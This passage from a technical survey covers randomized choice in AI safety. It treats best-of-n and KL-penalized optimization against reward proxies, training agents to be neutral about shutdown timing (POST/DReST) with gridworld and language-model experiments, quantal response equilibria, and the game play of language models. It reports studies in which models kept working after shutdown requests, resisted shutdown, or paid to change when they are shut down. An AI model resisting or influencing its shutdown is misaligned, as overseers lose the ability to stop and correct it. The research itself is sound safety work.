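As n grows, the possible gain from best-of-n sampling rises much more slowly than the maximum factor by which it can multiply the probability of a ruinous action. *From Curiosity to Caution* shows that when true values are normally distributed, best-of-n gains at most √(2 log n) standard deviations, even with a perfect proxy. Going from n = 100 to n = 10,000 raises this limit from 3.0 to 4.3, while the maximum factor rises a hundredfold.

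*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. It finds that accuracy can fall as n grows, even when all scores are normally distributed, if the scores of incorrect answers vary enough. Suppose half the answers are correct, with scores of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the incorrect answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Correct answers are then twice as common as incorrect ones at a score of 2, but incorrect answers are 65 times as common as correct ones at a score of 5. When n is large, the selected answer usually has a score in this higher range and is therefore usually incorrect.

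Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) compared both methods in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard to judge up to 300,000 pairs of replies. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these judgments, then optimized against each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies per prompt. They tried values of n up to 8,192 for best-of-n and reweighted the same replies by exp(β × proxy value) for the KL penalty.

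The two methods behaved almost identically. In both, the highest gold score reached at any level of optimization grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation under best-of-n and 99.1% under the KL penalty, while a straight line in M explained only 57% and 56%. For the 4-billion-parameter proxy, the curve explained 97.2% and 97.0%. When noisy judgments reversed a third of the labels, the curve still fitted well, though log M fitted equally well for the smallest proxy.

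Aouad and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed true values, the gain is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence and at most roughly proportional to √(log M). They conclude that the permitted divergence should grow with log M. More data therefore justifies more optimization, but the justified amount grows slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%.

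The agreement between the two methods doesn't extend to extreme errors. Each reply in the experiment had a base probability of 1/8,192, so no multiplier could exceed 8,192 under either method. A policy trained with a KL penalty has no such limit and can produce replies the base almost never would.

A KL penalty still helps in training. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* found that policies optimizing an ordinary proxy performed much better with the penalty than without it. The penalty became unnecessary once the reward model was trained to give cautious scores to replies it might overrate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that steering training toward policies for which the reward model is more accurate works better than a KL penalty.

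### Constant odds or a cap

If the base has constant odds, a KL-penalized policy satisfies Luce's IIA and regularity, but it has a cap only if the proxy values are bounded. Best-of-n has a cap for any values but violates both axioms. A designer can get both axioms and a cap from a KL-penalized policy by bounding the values and setting βR to log(1/q), which gives a capped Luce rule like the one in the comparison with quantilizers.

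How much proxy value the KL-penalized agent gives up depends on the menu. With a cap of 100 and values between 0 and 1, β is 4.6. If one good action has a base probability of one in 1,000 and everything else is worth 0, the KL-penalized agent takes the good action 9.1% of the time, compared with 9.5% for best-of-100 and 10% for the quantilizer. But if values under the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the KL-penalized agent's average proxy value is only 0.79, compared with 0.99 for best-of-100. Its largest multiplier on that menu is about 4.7, far below the permitted 100.

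Raising β to 100 would bring the average to 0.99 and keep every multiplier on that menu at or below about 100. But on a menu where one overrated action scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the same agent would take the overrated action almost every time, even if the base took it only once in a million decisions. With the same base, best-of-100 would take it at most once in 10,000 decisions.

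## Randomizing over when the agent is shut down

A probability cap keeps an agent from resisting shutdown only if resistance is rare in the base distribution. Another proposal, which needs no base distribution, is to train the agent to choose at random how long it runs, so that it has no preference about when it is shut down.

Current models sometimes keep working when told to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded agent sessions and let models check whether each request was genuine. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Depending on the set of tasks, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7%. Some models confirmed that the request was genuine and carried on anyway, saying they had work to finish.

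### Preferences only between runs of equal length

A trajectory is one complete run of an agent, from start to shutdown. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) want agents to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. They call this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). They define preference only in terms of behavior. An agent prefers x to y if it always chooses x over y, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random between them.

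Let a and c be long runs worth 1 and −1, and let b be a short run worth 0. A POST agent always chooses a over c, but randomizes between b and either of them. Its preferences are incomplete, so no single utility function represents them. The randomizing can't come from indifference, because an agent indifferent between b and both long runs would also be indifferent between a and c. The incompleteness is deliberate, because the theorems showing that agents have an incentive to prevent or cause shutdown assume complete preferences.

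Thornley and colleagues measure the two halves of POST separately. If P(l) is the probability that a run has length l, and C is the value the agent collects in it, then

neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

usefulness = Σ P(l) × E[C | l] / M(l),

where M(l) is the most that any policy could collect on average in a run of length l. Neutrality is the entropy of the run's length. With two possible lengths it goes from 0, when the agent always picks the same one, to 1 at even odds. Usefulness is the share of the available value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. An agent that always picks the long run and does its best there has a usefulness of 1 and a neutrality of 0.

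### A reward for varying the length

In the main example, an agent moves around a small grid with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The run ends after four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best short run collects the coin worth 2, and the best long run collects the coin worth 3.

The agent plays this grid many times in a row. Each run is a mini-episode, and the whole series is a meta-episode. In mini-episode i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

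λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

N is the number of earlier mini-episodes of the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could collect at this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Thornley and colleagues call this reward function Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

If we ignore the usual discount for later rewards, dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run worth 1 each. The other factor then raises the reward for whichever length the agent has used less. With λ = 0.9, the first run earns 1 at either length. If it was long, a second long run earns 0.95 and a short one earns 1.05. After two long runs, a third earns 0.90 and a short one earns 1.11.

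The agent must not remember its earlier choices. If it did, it could alternate between long and short runs without randomizing, which earns 2.054 over two mini-episodes. An agent that can't tell the mini-episodes apart has to use the same probabilities in each. It earns 1.949 over the two if it always chooses the long run, and 2.001 on average if it chooses each length with equal probability, so it does best by randomizing.

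Thornley and colleagues state as a theorem that, in any meta-episode with more than one mini-episode, every policy that maximizes expected reward is maximally useful and maximally neutral. Such a policy is maximally useful because the factor that depends on λ is always positive, so whatever length the agent chooses, it gains by collecting as much as possible.

The part about neutrality fails for long meta-episodes, according to a calculation that is original here. For an agent without memory that does its best at each length, the expected reward in mini-episode i is

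λ^(−(i − 1)/k) × Σ P(l) × (1 − (1 − λ) × P(l))^(i − 1).

In the paper's own experiment, which uses two lengths, λ = 0.9 and 64 mini-episodes, choosing each length with 50% probability earns a total of 66.9. Choosing one with 32% probability and the other with 68% earns 67.6. This is because late in a long series, choosing a length the agent has seldom used brings a large bonus, so the agent gains by using one length less often. With 32 mini-episodes, even odds are best.

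This error does little damage to the proposal. An agent that splits its choices 32 to 68 still chooses at random, which is all that POST requires. If training credits each choice only with the reward from its own mini-episode, training still pushes the agent toward even odds, because the length it chooses less often earns more reward on average.

### The axioms, and why softmax fails

Under the rule that DReST is meant to produce, the agent chooses among the trajectory lengths on the menu with equal probability, then takes the best trajectory of the chosen length, splitting the probability evenly between ties. The table, also worked out here, compares this rule with softmax at β = ln 3. Trajectories a, a′ and c are long, and b is short.

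| | {a, b} | {b, c} | {a, b, c} | {a, a′, b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over lengths | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 |
| Softmax | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.69, 0.23, 0.08 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 |
| Chance of a long run under softmax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The length-first rule is a random utility model, and therefore regular. Its random ranking puts the lengths in a random order and then ranks the trajectories within each length by value.

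This rule violates Luce's IIA, because the agent is equally likely to choose b or c from {b, c}, but adding a reduces c's probability to zero and leaves b's at 0.50. It also violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, because the agent may choose b but never c from {a, b, c}, yet may choose c from {b, c}. It violates monotonicity too, because a is worth more than b but is no more likely to be chosen.

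Copies of the same length cause no problem, because adding a′ splits a's probability between a and a′ and leaves b's unchanged. Adding different long trajectories, however many, also cannot raise the total probability of a long run above one half.

Under softmax over whole trajectories, by contrast, the odds of a long run against a short one are

Σ exp(β × v(x)) over the long runs / Σ exp(β × v(x)) over the short runs.

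Every added long trajectory increases the numerator, however bad it is. In the table, adding c to {a, b} raises the chance of a long run from 0.75 to 0.77, although c is the worst of the three. The effect is much larger in a grid. With four possible moves per step and four extra steps, each way of reaching the button leads to 256 long trajectories. A short trajectory would have to be worth about 5.5/β more than each of these to be as likely as all of them combined. A softmax agent therefore tends to run longer simply because there are more long trajectories.

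Thornley and colleagues reject softmax for another reason. They want some actions to have a probability near zero. Their rule most closely resembles a nested logit with one nest per trajectory length, no preference between nests, and strict maximization within each nest.

That strict maximization means the rule has no probability cap. If the proxy overrates a harmful long trajectory, the agent takes it half the time, even if people would almost never do so. Duplicates also cause a new problem if the designer divides time too finely. With one short length and nine slightly different long ones, a uniform choice of length produces a long run 90% of the time, so someone has to decide which durations count as the same.

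### Lack of preference or strength of preference

Suppose an agent picks a long run over a short one 60% of the time. Thornley and colleagues take this to mean that it lacks a preference between them. Under Luce's rule with exponential weights, it mildly prefers the long run, valuing it ln(1.5)/β, or about 0.41/β, more than the short one. It would then usually sacrifice anything worth less than that to turn a short run into a long one. The safety of the proposal therefore depends on which interpretation fits the agent.

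Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, give tests for three possible sources of random choice:

- Indifference: the options with positive probability are exactly the best ones under a complete ranking.
- Indecision: they are exactly the options that no other option on the menu beats, under a ranking that may leave some pairs uncompared.
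- Experimentation: the agent has a complete ranking and tries worse options less often.

One of their examples matches the length-first rule on a, b and c. The chooser picks between a and b, and between b and c, with even odds, but always takes a over c. No complete ranking fits these choices, so they attribute the randomness to indecision. The example also fails the test for experimentation, because the even odds against b would make a and c equally good.

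A softmax agent trivially passes the test for indifference, since every option has positive probability. It also passes the test for experimentation, with the options ranked by weight. Ok and Tserenjigmid warn that passing a test shows only that an explanation is possible. In another of their examples, someone chooses x over y 99% of the time. These choices pass the test for indifference, but they find it more plausible that the person prefers x and occasionally chooses y by mistake.

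When an agent randomizes between a long run and a short run, the odds may reflect how strongly it prefers each one, or the agent may treat the two lengths as incomparable. Its choices between one such pair can't distinguish these explanations. A better test is to improve the long run and see whether the odds change. They should change under the first explanation and stay the same under the second. A more direct test is to offer the agent a way to change its chance of shutdown by giving up something it values.

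### From random lengths to accepting shutdown

Thornley and colleagues argue that agents in the real world choose between lotteries, each of which gives every possible run length some probability, and never choose a length outright. Resisting shutdown only makes later shutdown more likely, so an agent that randomizes between long and short runs need not resist shutdown half the time.

Under risk, the agent needs to satisfy a condition called Neutrality, which is different from the entropy measure. Suppose two options, x and y, give positive probability to the same lengths. If x is at least as good as y given each length, and better given at least one, the agent must always choose x. It therefore never accepts worse results at each length to change the probabilities of the lengths.

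For example, suppose an agent has a 65% chance of being shut down at an early time, when its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down at a later time, when it would score 9. The expected score is 5.1. The agent could spend effort to change the chances to 25% and 75%, but this would lower the scores to 1 and 7. The expected score would rise to 5.5, so an agent that maximizes expected score would do it. A neutral agent would refuse, because its work would score lower at either shutdown time.

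POST covers only outcomes that are certain, not lotteries, so it doesn't imply Neutrality by itself. The proof adds conditions in several steps. One condition is that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Together with POST, this implies that the agent has no preference between lotteries whose possible outcomes have no lengths in common.

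Lotteries that share some lengths but not all are harder to compare. Suppose an agent can choose a short run that earns $3, or a lottery that gives a short run earning $2 with probability 2/3 and a long run earning $5 otherwise. Preferring the $3 option looks reasonable, because it is better in two cases out of three and incomparable in the third, but preferences of this kind can form a cycle. Thornley and colleagues construct six options in which each beats the next in this way and the last beats the first. An agent whose preferences never form a cycle, and which doesn't arbitrarily act on some of these comparisons and not others, therefore can't have a preference between any such lotteries.

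The most important added condition is that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to shift probability between them. For example, a customer who is happy to let a wheel pick the ice cream flavor shouldn't bribe the server to bias the wheel. An agent that lacked a preference but still made such a sacrifice could get the same shift without giving anything up, by changing its own odds of picking each outcome whenever it can choose freely between them. Together with the earlier conditions, this condition implies Neutrality.

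The last step assumes that resisting shutdown uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. For each way of resisting, there must be a way of complying that is no worse at any length and better at some. The agent then never resists, provided it never chooses an option when a preferred one is available. But if an action delays shutdown and improves the work at every length, Neutrality requires the agent to take it.

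The argument about free shifts is persuasive for an agent whose choices are already consistent across situations. It is less persuasive for a trained model, which may have learned to randomize in one kind of situation and maximize in another.

### Experiments in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins. Each agent stored its action probabilities in a table and trained for 131,072 mini-episodes. In the main grid, the DReST agents had an average neutrality of 0.99, compared with 0.20 for the others, which pressed the button almost every time. Usefulness was 0.90 for the DReST agents and 0.94 for the others.

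Designers may not know m, the best possible result at each length, so Thornley and colleagues also trained agents without dividing by m, in a grid where one coin was worth 1 and the other between 0.01 and 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A neutrality of 0.5 corresponds to a split of about 89 to 11, so the choice remained random but could depend strongly on the reward.

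In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used neural networks instead of tables. They trained agents on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. On the test grids, DReST agents reached neutralities of 0.75 and 0.77, while agents with the ordinary reward scored zero. DReST agents also had higher usefulness scores on these grids, at 0.74 for both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents were more useful on the training grids, and Cullen and colleagues suspect that randomizing reduces overfitting.

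### Experiments with language models

Cullen and colleagues first fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice questions about gridworlds. It reached a neutrality of 0.97 and chose to influence a human overseer in 47% of tests, compared with 91% after ordinary training. In October 2026 they reported that the order of the answer options had partly caused their language-model results. They reran the experiments with four larger models, shuffling the options and having the models do some reasoning before each answer.

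In the new training questions, the model reads about a task, such as analyzing a dataset, and chooses a shutdown time and a better or worse piece of work. Cullen and colleagues trained five copies of each model with each reward on 2,048 questions, then tested them on 500 questions from new kinds of task. Neutrality was at most 0.06 after ordinary training and between 0.65 and 0.88 after DReST. A model that chose between shutdown times with exactly even odds would average about 0.90, because the estimate uses eight answers per question. Usefulness was at least 0.99.

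The models then faced 500 choices like the one between expected scores of 5.1 and 5.5, although their training had included no questions about risk. In another 300 questions, paying to influence shutdown raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table gives the share of answers in which the models paid.

| Model | Neutrality after DReST | Main test: ordinary | Main test: DReST | Small gain: ordinary | Small gain: DReST |
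|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.76 | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.65 | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.88 | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST reduced the share in every case, but a neutral agent would never give anything up to change when it is shut down. The most random model, gpt-oss-20b, still did so in three-quarters of the main test. These models choose shutdown times at random when the choice is free, but often give something up to change them under risk. The argument about free shifts is supposed to rule out this combination.

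General randomness doesn't fully explain the reduction. It would push the shares toward 50%, but two models fell below 50% on the small-gain test, which Cullen and colleagues added after noticing that the effect was largest for small gains. The models still influenced shutdown in 95% to 100% of cases where doing so improved the work at some length and worsened it at none. They influenced it in only 3% to 8% of cases where doing so lowered both the expected score and the score at each length. Raising the untrained Qwen model's temperature to 1.6 changed its shares by at most two percentage points, though this never made its choice of length as random as DReST did.

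### Is the cost worth paying?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that POST agents give up too much performance. Thorstad compares them to a tax dodger who reasons that it is better not to have paid, whether or not jail follows, but forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. A POST agent likewise does its best at each run length and ignores that it could achieve more by choosing a longer run.

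In Thorstad's example, a run on a grid lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three. However many coins we put within reach of the longer run, the agent still presses the button only half the time, so the number of coins it can lose has no limit. As a share of the maximum, the loss is at most half with two equally likely lengths, but it approaches 90% with ten lengths if only one of them is worth anything. Usefulness doesn't measure this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best run of the same length.

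Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense, but reply that an agent in the real world won't be choosing lengths at random. They cite a proof that POST, with further conditions, implies a stronger form of Neutrality, under which the agent maximizes expected utility as if it couldn't affect its chances of shutdown. A person who was certain they couldn't influence when they would die could still work and plan well. On this account, the agent loses performance only where it would have done better by giving something up to keep itself running. In the example with scores, the agent refuses to do so, as the designer wanted, and loses 0.4 points out of 5.5.

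This reply answers the claim that POST agents would be useless, but they would still lose some usefulness whenever a longer run would be legitimate and valuable. People could limit this loss by deciding for themselves when to extend a run. The experiments don't show how large the loss would be, because they measure performance only at a given length. Cullen and colleagues leave the overall measurement to future work.

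Thorstad also doubts that the danger justifies the drawbacks. An earlier theorem by Thornley shows that, under six conditions, an agent that expects to do better if its shutdown button stays unpressed will prevent people from pressing it. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog may want to eat something off the street and still drop it when told to. A request can also warn an agent that continuing would be dangerous, and an agent that cares about human wishes has a reason to obey.

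Evidence on whether current models allow shutdown is mixed. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time while solving math problems. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% and 2% in two of them, but only to 72% in the third, Grok 4. In a follow-up by other researchers, clearer instructions eliminated resistance. The low rates in the tests by Biyani and colleagues suggest that most models usually comply with a clear request, though none complied every time. None of these tests involved a catastrophe, the case Thorstad considers.

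Thorstad's reply works only for agents that give human wishes enough weight. Thornley and colleagues intend POST as a second line of defense for agents that don't. They hope it is easier to train than full alignment because a run's length is easy to observe and reward. So far, training has been much more reliable at making models choose a run's length randomly than at stopping them from giving something up to change that length.

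## Quantal response when agents face each other

So far, the value of an agent's action has not depended on how anyone else chooses. When two agents face each other, the value of each agent's actions depends on the other's choice probabilities, so noise in one agent's choices changes the behavior of both.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended randomized choice to this case. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player uses a noisy choice rule and has correct beliefs about how often the others choose each action. In the logit version, the rule is softmax:

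p(x) = exp(β × V(x)) / Σ exp(β × V(y)), where the sum runs over the player's actions y.

V(x) is the average payoff of action x against the other players' actual probabilities. Those probabilities come from the same formula, so all the equations must hold at once. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that a solution always exists. They also show that as the noise vanishes, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In almost every game, following the solution as the noise shrinks selects a single Nash equilibrium.

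### Raising one payoff from 1 to 9

In matching pennies, Row wants to match Column, and Column wants to avoid a match. Each cell gives Row's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) study what happens when Row's payoff for Up and Left rises from 1 to 9 and everything else stays the same. Let q be the probability of Up and p the probability of Left.

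In a Nash equilibrium, Row must choose Up exactly half the time, because otherwise Column would always choose the side that exploits the imbalance. The raise doesn't change Column's payoffs, so q, Row's probability of choosing Up, stays at 1/2. Up now earns Row 10p − 1 on average and Down earns 1 − 2p, where p is Column's probability of choosing Left. These are equal at p = 1/6, so p falls from 1/2 to 1/6.

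The logit equilibrium after the raise solves

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (12p − 2))),

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (2 − 4q))).

At β = 1, the solution is q = 0.76 and p = 0.26. Up then earns Row 1.15 more than Down, and softmax turns that gap into odds of 3.1 to 1 in favor of Up. Column would do better by always choosing Right, but its choices are too noisy to exploit Row fully. At β = 10, q = 0.54 and p = 0.17, close to the Nash equilibrium.

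People do respond to their own payoff. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) describes a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt with a similar game, in which Row's largest prize was eight times the smallest. The Nash equilibrium again has Row choose each action half the time, but 96% of the people in Row's position chose the action with the largest prize.

That is more than logit equilibrium allows if both players have the same β. A calculation done for this report, using payoffs in the experiment's ratios, gives a maximum of 85%. When β is low, Row hardly responds to the large prize, and when β is high, Column avoids the side where Row could win it, so Row loses the reason to go for it. Giving Column a lower β than Row removes the limit.

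Logit equilibrium fits other games better. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) discuss a game in which two players each want the larger share of a prize but get nothing if they make the same choice. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each player concedes the larger share 25% of the time. Laboratory players did so 37% of the time, and logit equilibrium with β = 0.4 predicts about 39%. The same β also roughly matches the cooperation rate in a prisoner's dilemma experiment, although Goeree, Holt and Palfrey warn that a β fitted to one experiment may not suit another.

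### A copied strategy changes the opponent

Softmax gives a duplicated action extra probability. In a game, the opponent responds to that. Suppose Row can carry out Up in two ways that have exactly the same consequences. The first equation becomes

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (12p − 2) − ln 2)),

where q is now the combined probability of both versions, and the equation for Column stays the same. The table gives the solutions at β = 1, also worked out here, for the game with the payoff of 9.

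| Game | Up, all versions | Left | Row's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Logit equilibrium | 0.76 | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| Logit, two versions of Up | 0.81 | 0.23 | 1.13 |
| Logit, two versions of Down | 0.71 | 0.30 | 1.54 |
| Logit, 100 versions of Up | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The copy of Up makes Column choose Left less often, although it gives neither player anything new to do. If Column hadn't reacted, the combined probability of Up would have risen to 0.86. Column's reaction holds it to 0.81 and lowers Row's average payoff by about a sixth. A copy of Down has the opposite effect, so Row gains from listing its worse action twice. The Nash equilibrium stays the same in every case, however the copied action's probability is split between the copies.

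With 100 versions of Up, Column chooses Left so rarely that Up earns Row less than Down does. Row still chooses Up 98% of the time because there are so many versions of it.

How a modeler draws a game can matter in the same way. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) applies quantal response equilibrium to games with several moves in sequence, where players randomize at each move. Its predictions systematically contradict the invariance principle, which requires equivalent descriptions of a game to have the same solution.

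### Can the model be wrong?

Quantal response doesn't have to be softmax. Goeree and colleagues call a player's rule regular if it meets four axioms:

- Interiority: every action has positive probability.
- Continuity: the probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs.
- Responsiveness: raising an action's expected payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely.

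"Regular" has a different meaning here than in the regularity axiom, which concerns adding actions to a menu. None of the four axioms compares menus, so a regular quantal response can violate Luce's IIA. Goeree and colleagues construct a regular rule for three actions under which raising one action's payoff makes another action more likely.

The axioms still imply that Row chooses Up more often when its payoff for Up and Left rises. Suppose q fell or stayed the same. Column would then choose Left at least as often as before. Up would therefore pay Row more than before the raise, and Down would pay no more, so responsiveness would require q to rise, which is a contradiction. With the payoff of 9, monotonicity also requires q to be at least 1/2 and p to lie between 1/6 and 1/2. Only a sixth of possible pairs of probabilities meet these conditions. The pair in the last row of the table doesn't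 meet them, so an observer who counted the 100 versions as one action would wrongly conclude that Row or Column was not following a regular rule.

McKelvey and Palfrey's original model instead gives each player a random utility model, with noise added to the payoffs. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that without further restrictions on the noise, this model can fit any behavior in any such game. For example, suppose one action pays 1 and another pays 2. The payoff of 2 has no noise, while the noise on the payoff of 1 is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 otherwise. This noise averages zero, as the model requires, but 90% of the time it raises the payoff of 1 to 3, so the player chooses the worse action. This can happen even when the noise on the two actions has the same distribution, as long as it is suitably correlated.

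Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work nearly always assumes independent, identically distributed noise, which makes the rule regular and therefore rules out most outcomes. The rule is also regular under the weaker condition that swapping the noise terms of any two actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues address the same worry by predicting a set of possible outcomes without choosing a formula for the noise.

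The reply is sound, but it depends on the assumption about noise. Tests of random utility usually compare choices from different menus, but one game gives each player only one menu. Adding more games helps if the noise stays the same across them. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) uses a series of matching pennies games and assumes no formula for the noise. It rejects quantal response equilibrium for the pooled data, but for more than half of the individual players it can't reject quantal response.

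### Computing equilibria and staying close to human play

In the game with the payoff of 9, we can't find the equilibrium by letting the players take turns responding to each other, even at β = 1. If we start near the equilibrium, Column's probability of Left swings further and further, until it alternates between about 0.12 and 0.63. If we move it only a tenth of the way toward Column's new response each time, it settles at 0.26. Softmax agents that learn against each other can cycle in the same way if they adjust too quickly.

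Standard software exists for larger games. *Doing statistical game theory* demonstrates one such program, Gambit, on matching pennies data that McKelvey and Palfrey had analyzed. One common method starts at β = 0, where every player chooses uniformly at random, and follows the solution as β rises.

Learning agents can also reach such an equilibrium without anyone setting out to compute it. A softmax response maximizes expected payoff plus an entropy bonus. If several agents with this objective train together in a one-shot game and their policies stop changing, those policies form a logit equilibrium.

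A designer who wants an agent to play well with people can replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty for moving away from human play. Meta's Cicero, which reached a high human level at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, used such a penalty when planning its moves. If the human base distribution splits an action's probability among its versions, the total probability of Up stays the same however many versions there are, so Column has no reason to change its play.

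### Fits to language models

Logit equilibrium fits the play of language models much worse than that of people. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected 201,600 decisions by six models of OpenAI's GPT-5 series in twelve games with two actions per player, for which human data already existed. They fitted one β to each combination of game and players. The average KL divergence between observed and predicted play was 0.009 for people and 0.243 for pairs of AI models. For people, the fitted equilibrium therefore gave the observed outcomes probabilities about 1% below their actual frequencies, on a geometric average. For AI models, the shortfall was 22%.

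Zhao and colleagues propose an alternative that lets the players' actions be correlated. It limits how much a player can gain by deviating from each action and selects the most random joint distribution within those limits. For pairs of AI models, this reduced the divergence only to 0.235, even though it has four adjustable numbers per game instead of one. They find that their alternative has difficulty fitting very concentrated play.

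Foster's experiment helps explain why noisy choice may be the wrong description. It tested six language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on versions of the game in which 96% of people went for the large prize. With reasoning turned on, the models in Row's position chose that action in 95% to 99.7% of replies. Their choices involved very little randomness, although the overall rates resembled a human response to payoffs. For example, Gemma 4 chose the same action in all 40 replies to 65 of 72 versions of the prompt with larger prizes. When the game was symmetric, all six models almost always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Each action's overall frequency was close to one half only because Foster listed each action first equally often. Anyone fitting softmax to the pooled replies would mistake a fixed rule about position for random choice.

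The models often identified the equilibrium correctly. In all 16 Gemma 4 replies that Foster read, the model computed the correct probabilities and then argued for a single action. Even when told to choose an action with a specific probability other than one half, most of the models, when reasoning, always or nearly always chose the likelier action.

Giving the models a random number generator reduced the average error on this task from 15 to 19 percentage points to 3 or less. It helped less in the game, where using it was optional. Gemma 4 used the generator in 7% of decisions with the larger prizes. For four of the six models, Foster estimates that an opponent who knew how they tended to play could earn 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. A language model that samples its words at random doesn't necessarily choose its actions at random, so a designer who needs a particular choice rule should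 have ordinary software draw the action.

Estimates of β for language models need the same caution. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, gave four open-weight models 144 games with two actions per player. They fitted a softmax response that assumes the opponent chooses uniformly. This isn't an equilibrium, because the belief about the opponent is fixed. Three of the models responded to payoff differences about twice as strongly as people did, while the reasoning model GPT-OSS was in the human range. The models always generated their most likely next word, with no random sampling, so the fitted noise reflects differences between games and between four ways of presenting each game. It doesn't measure how often a model would change its answer to the same prompt.

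Such estimates also don't measure a stable trait. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) ran 22 older models 30 times on each of 13 games. It used a version of quantal response in which players think a limited number of steps ahead, and deeper thinkers have a higher β. The estimated average depth for OpenAI's o1 was 4.7 in a competitive game but 0.14 in a game of the prisoner's dilemma type. A model that cooperates because it values cooperation could get a low depth estimate.

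Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, checked their own earlier results from 1,855 games among seven models. A limit on reply length had caused some models to return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves. In the corrected data from a bluffing game, the models' bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73%. Each model's past rate predicted its new choices at least as well as every equilibrium they tried, including quantal response. Rewording the prompt raised one model's rate from 8% to about 65%. They conclude that a fitted β summarizes one model's behavior under one set of payoffs and does not measure its rationality.

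### A noisy human at the off switch

A person overseeing a machine can also choose noisily. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a machine considers an action worth U to a human, while switching off is worth 0. The machine wants what the human wants but is unsure of U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human, who knows U, decide. If the human allows the action with probability π(U), the machine's incentive to wait is

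Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive, so Δ is never negative. Waiting lets the human block harmful actions without losing any value from good ones.

Now suppose the human is a softmax chooser, so that π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)). *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a similar model, adding noise to the human's values for both options, which gives softmax if the noise has a Gumbel distribution. The human sometimes blocks good actions and allows bad ones. A machine that is certain of a nonzero U has no reason to wait, because the human can only introduce errors.

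An uncertain machine has to compare the human's errors with its own. Suppose the action is worth 1 with probability r and −1 otherwise, and let ε = 1 / (1 + exp(β)) be the human's error rate. In this example, which is worked out here, waiting is worth r − ε and acting is worth 2r − 1. If r is at least 1/2, the difference is

Δ = (1 − r) − ε.

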